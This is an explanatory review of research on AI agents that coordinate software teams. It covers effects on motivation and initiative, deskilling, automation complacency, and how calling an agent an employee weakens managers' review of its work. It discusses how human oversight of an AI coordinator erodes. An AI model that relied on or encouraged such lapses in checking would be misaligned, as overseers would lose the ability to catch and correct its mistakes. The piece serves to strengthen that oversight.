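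Better tools might help more, though they seem to make up for poor record-keeping more easily than for poor judgement. In Project Vend, an earlier collaboration between Andon Labs and Anthropic, a Claude-based agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The first version lost money. With a newer model, a customer database and inventory tools, the agent mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, but The Next Web reports that it remained naive about contracts and impostors.

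Much of what went wrong with the late employee was poor record-keeping. Counting three late arrivals in 30 days takes no judgement, so ordinary attendance software could have done it and alerted Luna, or a person at Andon Labs, after the third instead of leaving the matter until there had been 17. A software team can likewise have its ticket system flag every bug that has gone an hour without an owner, so that nobody has to rely on the coordinator to remember.

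## Whether being directed reduces motivation and initiative

Even a coordinator that plans well may leave people less willing to do anything it hasn't assigned. Maya might fix the card bug by Thursday, as told, and never mention that the whole module needs a rewrite. For about fifty years, work psychologists have studied how direction by human managers affects people, and a few recent experiments have put software in the manager's place. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments below compared how much people started on their own when an AI agent assigned tasks with how much they started when it suggested them.

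### Why autonomy should motivate people

In the early twentieth century, Frederick Taylor and other engineers argued that factories would produce more if managers decided how to do each task and workers followed their instructions. Henry Ford's assembly line applied the idea on a huge scale. But as Mücke (2024) recounts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Unknown about Job Autonomy*, simpler jobs often made workers less satisfied and more likely to stay away or quit. Researchers began to look for ways to make jobs richer again.

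Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham's job characteristics model (1976) became the most influential account of how to make jobs motivating. It names five features: using varied skills, completing a whole piece of work, doing work that matters to other people, getting feedback, and having autonomy. According to the model, autonomy motivates people by making them feel responsible. When people decide how and when to do a job, the result depends more on their own effort and judgement than on the quality of their instructions. If the coordinator tells Maya to replace the card form and payments still fail, she can report that she did what was asked. She is more likely to want to know why they fail if replacing the form was her own decision.

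Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. It distinguishes autonomous motivation, where people act because they find something interesting or worthwhile, from controlled motivation, where they act for a reward, to avoid punishment or out of guilt. *Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) explains that a controlling manager's behaviour implies that the manager initiates action, so employees come to see the cause of their actions as outside themselves. If that is right, constantly assigning tasks to people should reduce their initiative, apart from any effect on their mood.

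In this theory, people act autonomously when they do a task wholeheartedly, which they can do even with an assigned task if they see why it matters. Slemp and colleagues count giving reasons and taking employees' point of view as ways for a manager to support autonomy. A coordinator might therefore do little harm if it writes "Customers can't pay and you know this module best, so could you take it before the dashboard?" and more if it writes only "Fix by Thursday".

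### How strong the link is

Meta-analyses broadly support both theories. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) combined 259 studies of almost 220,000 workers. Autonomy and the other motivating features of jobs together accounted for 34% of the variation in job satisfaction and 25% of the variation in subjective ratings of performance. The link with objective measures of performance was weaker. According to Mücke, autonomy was the only one of Hackman and Oldham's five features that was still linked to objective performance.

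Mücke's dissertation includes a later meta-analysis with Anja Iseke, covering 370 studies and 195,890 people. People with more autonomy again performed better, and the link was moderate. Iseke and Mücke also separated three kinds of autonomy. Freedom to make decisions was linked to better performance mainly because people were more motivated, while freedom over scheduling was linked to it because people were under less strain. In a separate survey of 255 employees, people with more freedom over decisions and methods were more engaged, but freedom over scheduling was unrelated to engagement.

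If these links are causal, it matters a great deal which part of the work a coordinator takes over. Telling Maya to fix the bug before Thursday's release might tire her without making her care less about the product. Telling her how to fix it, or choosing for her which of the module's problems to work on, would be more likely to reduce her motivation.

*Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and Star, 2026) combined 192 studies. The correlations between autonomous motivation and engagement, well-being, performance and satisfaction ranged from 0.19 to 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squared, these correlations show that autonomous motivation accounts for roughly 4% to 24% of the variation in each outcome. Controlled motivation had no clear relationship with any of these outcomes, but pressure from outside was associated with slightly more burnout.

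Some of Hagger and Star's results lend support to assigning work. In their statistical model, seeing the value of one's work had a much stronger link with job satisfaction than enjoying it (0.77 compared with 0.19), and about as strong a link with performance. Feeling competent predicted enjoyment at least as well as feeling autonomous did. A coordinator that gives people work they are good at and tells them who needs it might make up for some of the choice it takes away.

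However, all 192 studies were correlational, and 157 measured everything only once. Nearly all relied on employees' own reports of how they were doing. Managers may give more freedom to people who already perform well, and people who like their job may describe the same boss as more supportive than people who don't. Maya's freedom to pick her own work could be a result of her good record rather than its cause.

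### What happens when someone changes the job

Studies of deliberate changes to jobs avoid some of these problems. Transformative Work Design (2018), a research group, reviewed 49 cases in which management redesigned people's jobs. Performance improved in 71% of the cases, and the effects were mixed in 25% and negative in 4%. Some of the redesigns gave people more autonomy, but others introduced workers to the people who benefited from their work or strengthened relationships between colleagues. The figures are therefore better evidence for redesigning jobs in general than for autonomy alone. The success rate may also be too high, because companies may be less willing to let researchers write about a failure.

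*More direction but less freedom* (2024) reports experiments that come closer to comparing assigning with suggesting. Rules for a task gave people a stronger sense of direction but made them feel less free, and the loss of freedom reduced their enjoyment. One experiment with 121 students compared rules with examples. Rules raised the sense of direction by 0.55 standard deviations and lowered the sense of freedom by 0.78. With examples, the changes were 0.25 and 0.22, and both could be due to chance.

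An example that people are free to ignore is much like a suggestion. On this evidence, a coordinator that only suggests how to do something would preserve most of people's sense of freedom, but it might give some of them less direction than they want. Ines, who has never touched the card module, could be grateful for a rule that Maya would find insulting. However, the experiments concerned how people do a task, and a decision about who does it may feel quite different.

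### When teams manage themselves

A team can have a lot of autonomy as a group while its members have little, or the reverse. Research on teams mostly finds that group autonomy helps. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Relationships Between Team Design Features and Team Performance* (Stewart, 2006) covered 93 studies and found that more autonomous teams performed better, though the size of the difference depended on the task.

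In *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat*, Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez-Mulé (2022) combined 69 studies of about 6,035 teams and found that teams with more autonomy organised their tasks better and had better working relationships. These were associated with higher performance and more positive attitudes. The benefit from better organised tasks was weaker when the work was routine.

In *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance*, John Cordery, Toby Wall and colleagues (2010) followed wastewater treatment teams over time and similarly found that more autonomy helped most where the work was uncertain. This makes sense because people who face an unfamiliar problem often know things about it that their manager doesn't, and they lose time if they have to wait for instructions. A coordinator would therefore do less harm by assigning routine refunds than by directing the search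 for a fault nobody has seen before.

Ryu and colleagues also found that the benefits of team autonomy did not vary with how much members depended on each other's work. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of assignment, that someone has to plan centrally when one person's task holds up another's. If members of such teams generally made choices that caused problems for each other, autonomy should have helped interdependent teams less. But an autonomous team can still plan jointly, so the finding is evidence against taking planning away from the team. It is not much evidence about what happens when each engineer picks a task without talking to the others.

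Claus Langfred's *Too much of a good thing?* (2004) describes how that can go wrong. Members of self-managing teams checked each other's work less when they trusted each other a great deal. This hurt performance when they also worked very independently, because nobody was well placed to notice mistakes. Suppose Maya changes how the module stores card numbers, and Tom doesn't look at her code because she is always careful. Ines's refund script still reads the old format, so it fails. A coordinator could help without assigning anything, by pointing out that the script and the module no longer match.

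Self-management can also leave people with less freedom than they had under a boss. In *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), James Barker studied a small manufacturing company that had replaced supervisors with self-managing teams. Members agreed on shared values, such as being reliable, and gradually turned them into strict rules, on punctuality for example. They enforced these rules on each other more tightly than their supervisors had, and a whole team's attention was harder to escape than one manager's.

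A coordinator that avoids directing work might therefore leave a junior engineer under the control of seven colleagues. If it posts a daily list of everybody's overdue tasks, it could make this worse without ever giving an order, because the list gives those colleagues something to enforce.

Letting people choose their teammates has mixed effects too. According to *Two Field Experiments on Self-Selection, Collaboration Intensity, and Team Performance* (2020), teams that chose their own members did worse than randomly formed teams when the task needed little collaboration, and tended to do better when it needed more. People also tended to team up with others of similar ability and the same gender. If a coordinator let engineers form their own groups, its strongest people might all end up on the same project.

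### Choosing a task or just getting the right one

If Maya gets the dashboard she wanted, it may not matter to her whether she picked it or the coordinator assigned it. Freyer, Radbruch and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of task (mis)matching and self-selection on intrinsic motivation and performance*, separated the effect of getting a preferred task from the effect of choosing it. In an online experiment with two tasks, they randomly gave some participants the task they preferred and others the task they didn't, and let a third group choose.

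People who chose their task or were given the one they preferred produced 0.25–0.42 standard deviations more than people given the task they liked less. A gain of that size would move an average member of the latter group to between the 60th and 66th percentile of that group. People with their preferred task worked faster and for longer, and those who had chosen it did better than those who had received it by chance.

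This suggests that a coordinator can get much of the benefit of choice by matching people to work they like. But it has to know what they like, and preferences change. Maya, for example, enjoyed the card module until last week. The easiest way to find out what she likes now is to ask her, but a coordinator that asks and then follows her answer has more or less let her choose.

Matching people to tasks that interest them can also lower their performance on other tasks. Shin and Grant (2018) found that employees at a Korean department store who were very highly motivated by one of their tasks performed worse, on average, on the others. In a laboratory experiment in the United States, people who had started with a very interesting task did worse on the next one if it was dull, but not if it was interesting. If a coordinator gives Maya the dashboard in the morning and the refunds in the afternoon,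 she may handle the refunds worse than if she had never worked on the dashboard.

None of this tests initiative directly. Freyer and colleagues offered two tasks, and nobody could propose another. People who choose from a coordinator's list may be happier and faster than people who receive orders, yet still depend on someone else to notice what needs doing.

### A manager in Minecraft

Experiments with AI managers have produced conflicting results. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. The 382 workers, all regular players, had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. A manager watched them through a character in the game and rated each attempt as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents. Workers rated how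 fair this was and how motivated they felt.

The researchers randomly gave each worker one of four kinds of manager.

| Manager | Average bonus per round | Motivation compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | 29 cents | – |
| Human player advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| AI following human-defined rules | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay | 11 cents | Lower |

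The rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts as intermediate and almost none as advanced, whereas human managers rated 46% as advanced. The AI therefore paid about 40% less, but workers found it no less fair. People whose human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves felt unfairly treated. This reaction was weaker with the rule-based AI, perhaps because people take a program's judgement less personally. The other AI cut bonuses by about 60%, and both fairness ratings and motivation fell.

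The 40% cut applied only to bonuses, so total pay fell by about 4%. Every worker also received $7.80 for taking part, and three average bonuses brought the total to $8.67 under a human manager and $8.34 under the rule-based AI. People in a real job might react very differently to losing 40% of their wages.

The finding that motivation held up is also uncertain. Motivation dropped slightly under the rule-based AI, which could have been due to chance, but the range of plausible values included a drop as large as the one Dong and colleagues found for the harsher AI. So the experiment can't show that the two systems affected motivation differently.

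The study's main limitation for AI coordinators is that no manager assigned anything. Dong and colleagues gave every worker the same goal and let them decide how to reach it, so that they would have some discretion. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to criticism and low pay from a machine than of how they respond to its orders.

The weaker emotional reaction could still carry over to assignments. Tom may resent a lead who gives him the refunds three weeks in a row but not mind when the coordinator does it. Similarly, the warehouse pickers rated lists as fairer when they thought an algorithm had assigned them. People seem to expect the opposite, though. When Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge imaginary jobs, they thought AI safety monitoring would make work less satisfying and meaningful than human supervision would, and adding a human supervisor to the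 AI didn't help. But people may dislike a job in a questionnaire more than they would dislike the same job in practice.

### Effort that nobody required

Other experiments measured what people did rather than how they felt. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 Americans who had volunteered to write a fundraising message for a food charity. The researchers told some that a group of people would judge the message and others that an AI would. They also paid some volunteers for good messages. They secretly timed how long each volunteer spent writing.

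Volunteers who cared less about food shortages than the typical participant wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less if they expected an AI to judge them, a drop of roughly 12–14%. Paying them didn't eliminate the drop. Volunteers who cared more wrote for just as long when they expected an AI to judge them.

The effect extended to optional work. The researchers invited volunteers to add hashtags to the campaign, and among unpaid volunteers who cared less, those facing an AI judge spent 16% less time on the hashtags. A week later, everyone learned how their message had done and could write a slogan without pay. Unpaid volunteers who got bad news from an AI spent 20% less time on the slogan than those who got the same news from people.

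Abel and colleagues traced about a quarter of the lost writing time to a belief that AI is bad at recognising a good message. Telling volunteers that the AI would look for sympathy and emotional impact, as people do, didn't reduce the loss. The rest may come from a more general dislike of being judged by a machine, which better software might not change.

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested an even smaller change in *When AI Does the Work*. They showed 3,628 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half the participants read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half read that AI software had. Everyone could then propose a slogan of their own.

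Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that 26% of participants offered ideas, and that labeling the slogans as AI-made lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%. The share fell even though participants thought the slogans were less creative when they carried the label, which might be expected to prompt more ideas.

### How far these results transfer

The Minecraft experiment varied the source and severity of ratings and pay, the fundraising experiment varied who would judge the volunteers, and the water slogan experiment varied who got the credit. None of them varied the assignment of work. An AI coordinator can set ratings and pay, judge people's work and give credit whether or not it also assigns the work.

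The slogan experiment applies most directly to coordinators that contribute ideas. When the agent posts its own diagnosis of the card bug, Maya may be less likely to add hers, even if the agent only meant to help. Suggesting ideas could then reduce initiative just as assigning work could, so the agent has a reason to ask what people think before it answers. The experiment took place in a survey, though, and participants had no stake in the campaign, while an engineer whose name is on the module has other reasons to speak up.

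The fundraising experiment suggests that when a coordinator's records affect people's reviews, engineers who care about the product would carry on as before, while those there mainly for the salary would do less of the work that nobody checks. A company can limit this effect by keeping the agent out of performance reviews. It can then learn whether assigning work reduces motivation or initiative by itself.

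Abel and colleagues mention a result closer to the question, from Granulo and colleagues (2024), who found that people who worked under algorithmic management helped their colleagues less. Maya might help Tom with his release without a ticket, and a team can lose a lot of this kind of help before it misses any deadlines.

All of these experiments were short. The Minecraft workers spent about 40 minutes on the study, and the volunteers' first session took about ten. People would presumably take months to lose the habit of starting things themselves, so short experiments might miss that decline entirely. They might instead exaggerate the problem because participants are still new to having an AI manager.

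### Contentment and initiative can part ways

People may stop minding direction and also stop taking initiative, so their happiness doesn't show whether direction reduces initiative. This limits the evidence on both sides. Supporters of assignment can cite people who were happy under a machine's direction, including the volunteers who preferred to let a robot plan their Lego work, while opponents can cite theories that predict unhappiness.

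Suppose Maya proposes rewriting the card module in the agent's first month as coordinator. The agent has already filled her week, so the rewrite doesn't happen, and she is annoyed. In the third month she notices another flaw and doesn't mention it. By the sixth month she has stopped looking for flaws, because finding them is no longer part of her job, and she goes home on time. If surveyed, she would report being more satisfied in the sixth month than in the first.

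Average ratings can also mislead when unhappy people quit. Suppose two of the eight engineers start most of the team's new projects, and they dislike the coordinator enough to rate their job 4 out of 10. The other six rate theirs 7, so the team's average is (2 × 4 + 6 × 7) ÷ 8 = 6.25. If the two quit, the average rises to 7, even though the team has lost the people who started most of its new projects.

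The slogan experiment shows on a small scale that feelings and behaviour can diverge. The AI label lowered people's ratings of how meaningful the task was by only 0.07 standard deviations, a drop few managers would notice, but voluntary contributions fell by 13%. Those contributions were not initiative in the full sense, because the researchers had asked for them.

Direction may also leave people content because it frees them from coordination work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that software developers who adopted AI spent less time on coordination and project management and more on core technical work, which made their work more autonomous. If a coordinator took over the status meetings and reminders, Maya might use the spare afternoon to begin the rewrite. She would probably report the same satisfaction if she had instead stopped looking for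 flaws.

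## Whether people keep the skill and attention to correct the coordinator

A motivated engineer can still follow a bad plan because she can't tell that it is bad or because she never checks. All three positions depend on people to correct the coordinator's mistakes. If the agent assigns work, people have to recognise a mistaken order and give a reason for departing from it. If it suggests work, they have to turn down poor suggestions. If it stays out until it has earned trust, the team has to run its own work until then, and later somebody has to notice if the agent stops deserving that trust.

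The positions differ in how much practice at planning they give people. An agent that assigns all the work relies heavily on people to catch errors in its plans, but gives them little practice at making plans themselves. If AI help weakens people's skills, or if people stop checking a machine that is usually right, this approach loses its main safeguard. If neither happens, a team that keeps its agent silent to preserve people's ability to correct it gives up useful help unnecessarily.

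### Doctors who used AI on some days

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to gain it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. The best-known evidence from a skilled profession concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

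*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the software arrived, the appointment date determined whether it was on, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

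The detection rate in these unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was higher than their unaided rate in the same months, but no better than their rate before the software arrived.

The number of colonoscopies at the clinics also rose, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that a busier schedule could have lowered detection. Osmani also questioned whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and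 colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the drop, but they had no comparison clinics without AI and no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

A Norwegian trial helps separate lost skill from changed habits. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

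| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed reliably from where it had started. The trial can't rule out some loss, though. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is not much smaller than the Polish drop.

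Pedersen and colleagues think both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The drop in the Polish doctors' performance may have been a lapse that ends once people know they are on their own. Doctors who are used to seeing the software draw a box around each polyp may search less thoroughly, even on days without it.

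If so, a team with a coordinator resembles the Polish clinics more than the Norwegian ones. The agent organises most of the work but sometimes misses a task or goes offline for an afternoon, and people have to take over at short notice with the habits they formed while it was running. Eight engineers who stopped using the agent permanently would probably start watching the channel again within weeks. That would be too slow to help if checkout failed while the agent was offline for an afternoon and each of them was waiting for it to name someone.

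The wider medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The researchers who ran that study call it "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" is a more accurate term than deskilling. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They consider this harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off and recording separately how well people do with and without it.

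### Developers who learned with AI

The Polish doctors already had the skill in question. A junior engineer who joins a team with a coordinator might never acquire it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects learning on the job. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, all participants took a quiz on Trio without AI.

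The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% gap. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group wasn't reliably faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

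Averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
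| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the library averaged about 69%, compared with 33% for the 12 who used it to avoid having to understand the library. The groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the first group may have scored higher because its members were more curious or able. Both the best scorers and the people who delegated everything let the assistant write their code, but the best scorers asked about the code afterwards.

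A coordinator could encourage the same behaviour. When it gives Maya the card bug, it could explain that the fix comes first because Tom can't test without it. A junior engineer reading the channel would then learn something about prioritising work. It could also ask the junior engineer to draft the week's plan and then comment on the draft. Both take longer than posting a finished plan, and people with a deadline tend not to ask why. The experiment may have had this problem too, since Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible.

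In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the developer Sean Goedecke objects to people treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The paper shows neither, because the two groups took about the same time and the quiz covered only Trio, a library that participants had first seen less than an hour earlier. Someone who needs Trio once may lose nothing by forgetting it.

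Two later studies of other skills point in a similar direction, though neither repeats the experiment. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was removed. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain part of that difference.

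*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two elite contests where competitors can't use AI. The paper's explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. A software team has no such contest, so it may not find out which engineers can plan a week's work on their own until the agent fails.

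### Whether guidance can teach

Guidance doesn't always hold people back. In a field experiment reported in *AI and Worker Learning*, Kim, Knight and colleagues (2024) randomly gave an AI tool to some of the gig workers who collect customers' orders from shop shelves for Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* also reports a field experiment at Instacart. It found that a tool of this kind, which guides workers to each product, improved their efficiency by 3.29% and the quality of their work by 3.83%.

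Workers with the tool picked items faster and caused fewer refunds, but they learned less from each repetition of the job. When Kim and colleagues took the tool away, these workers were at first less productive than those who had never had it, but they then improved faster, perhaps enough to catch up.

So the tool replaced skill while people were using it. It is less clear whether it also taught them anything. Their faster improvement afterwards could mean that they had learned a better way of working, or just that people who start further behind have more room to improve. The harm to learning was smaller among workers with more experience of the task. A team might therefore introduce a coordinator after a new engineer's first few months, once they have organised some work themselves.

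Evidence from call centres is more encouraging. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a study in which AI-suggested replies raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15%. The study attributes part of the gain to "durable worker learning rather than rote reliance". Each suggested reply is a worked example that staff can compare with their own and reuse from memory. Something similar may happen in medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

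By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care* found that patient deaths in California emergency departments fell less with experience after the departments adopted software that recommends treatments. Staff may have stopped learning from their cases, or the software may have helped inexperienced departments perform well sooner, leaving them less to learn.

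How much people learn from guidance seems to depend heavily on what it shows them. Support staff who see a complete answer can judge why it works, while a shopper who follows a route sees only the next shelf. An AI coordinator that writes "Maya, please fix this by Thursday" also shows people only the next step. It would teach more if it included the alternatives it had rejected. *Precise or Broad?*, by Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, studies how precise an algorithm's advice should be if an organisation wants people to keep their skill at making a series of decisions. For the payments team, broad advice might be to put card work before the dashboard this week, while precise advice would name a person and an hour for each task.

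### Why people stop watching a reliable machine

People who are able to correct the coordinator may still fail to do so because they aren't paying attention. Automation complacency means checking a machine's output too little because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance.

Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine for faults. They were supposed to catch any fault the system missed. For some people the system caught the same share of faults throughout, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied.

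This is probably because people check a machine about as often as they think they need to. When its reliability keeps changing, they can't conclude that occasional checks are enough, so they keep looking. When its reliability is steady, they check less and give more attention to the steering and fuel tasks. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people nothing to do except monitor the system, and they caught its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do, and engineers who receive assignments from a coordinator always have other work.

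Checking also becomes a worse use of time as the coordinator improves. Suppose each assignment takes two minutes to check. If one in five is wrong, an engineer finds a mistake for every 10 minutes of checking, on average. If one in 100 is wrong, finding a mistake takes 200 minutes, and most people would understandably stop checking.

A more reliable agent can still be safer overall, even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If 200 of 1,000 assignments are wrong and people catch 80% of those, 40 mistakes get through. If only ten are wrong and people catch 20%, eight get through. The team is better off with the more reliable agent unless its rare mistakes are much more harmful. Assigning a bug to the wrong engineer wastes an hour or so, but scheduling a change to customers' card data before anyone has tested it could do far more harm than 40 misdirected tickets. It makes sense to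 require a check on that kind of decision and let people skim the rest.

Complacency also depends on how much of the decision the machine takes over. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) combined 18 experiments. They used the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had distinguished, which range from gathering information to carrying out an action. Under this scheme, automation increases when a machine takes on later functions or does more within one.

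With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the machine functioned. But they were less aware of what was going on and did worse when it failed. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

That result weakens the case for having the coordinator suggest work instead of assigning it. A coordinator that reports who changed the card module and who has a free afternoon is analysing information. If it adds "Maya could take this", it has chosen an action, even though she can refuse. On this evidence, a suggestion may dull people's attention much as an assignment does, and a safer agent would post the facts and let people decide who takes the work. Listing several candidates falls between posting facts and suggesting one person, because people still have to compare the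 candidates.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so findings from simple tasks don't automatically apply to them. A software team has more time than a pilot, and several people see the same plan. Tom may catch a mistake that Maya missed, or he may assume she has already checked.

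The MIT robot experiments studied something closer to coordination, and people also lost track of their colleagues when the robot made the plan. This happened within about 200 seconds, too soon for anyone to have forgotten how to plan.

### Calling the agent an employee

What a company calls an agent can also affect how carefully people check it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. About 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on a staff or workflow chart.

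A week later, 813 of these managers completed an experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions, all containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee.

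Describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool made no detectable difference among managers overall. It lowered accuracy only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisation chart. In that group, those who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's work scored about 0.37 for accuracy, compared with 0.44 for those who thought a tool had produced it, which is the 16% drop that Wiles and colleagues report.

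The accuracy score, called F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged passages that were errors, and recall (*R*), the share of all errors that the manager found. The formula is F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). A manager who flags ten passages, eight of them correctly, in documents with 20 errors has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, which gives an F1 of about 0.53. Both were lower with the "AI employee" description, so managers missed more errors and raised more false alarms.

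The same managers took less responsibility for the documents. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability, they gave themselves about nine fewer and the AI system about eight more. They were also more likely to request an additional review (72% compared with 50%). Some of those requests were sensible, because the experiment paid managers to ask for a review if they had found less than half of the errors. But in a real company, the next reviewer might be just as inattentive.

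In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if the spreadsheet is called Steve, they may start to think Steve did. The managers didn't treat ALEX-3 like a human colleague either, since accuracy did not fall among those who thought they were reviewing a person's work.

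The 16% figure warrants caution. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to organisations with AI agents on a chart, that subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each description. Organisations also chose for themselves whether to list agents, so managers at those that did may differ from the rest in other ways. However, Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or use of AI.

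The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Some may have checked ALEX-3 less because they imagined six months of satisfactory work. But managers carefully reviewed the work of human Alex, who had also been there for six months, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

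The result matters because companies such as Google and Asana present AI coordinators as colleagues. The experiment suggests that this may do little harm at first but more as the idea of AI colleagues becomes normal, around the time other factors would also have led people to stop watching closely. A company that wants people to correct the agent has some reason to describe it as a tool the team's lead uses, even if it posts under its own name.

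Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This is straightforward for a budget document that one manager signs, but a coordinator's plan has no obvious owner. Maya sees that she is assigned the bug, Ines sees that she is assigned the refunds, and each may assume that somebody else has checked how the parts fit together. People in Google's teams similarly went quiet when the agent replied to a request for help. The payments lead could own the plan, but only if the lead reads all of it and has time to change it.

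### The skills that coordination uses

Almost all of this evidence concerns doing a task or checking finished work, such as finding a polyp, writing code or reviewing a budget. Coordinating a team involves different decisions, such as who should fix a bug when three people are busy and one is away on Wednesday. The direction of the findings may carry over to coordination, but there is no reason to expect the effect sizes to.

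The AI tools companies already use offer little evidence about whether people will keep the skill and attention to correct an AI coordinator. Dillon, Jaffe and Immorlica (2025) ran a six-month field experiment in which half of 7,137 workers received an AI tool in their email, document and meeting software. People who used it regularly spent 31% less time on email. Their time in meetings didn't change significantly, and the researchers conclude that the tool mainly affected things people could change on their own. The way people coordinated with each other stayed largely the same. An AI coordinator is meant to change that, so the absence of visible harm from earlier tools is not much reassurance.

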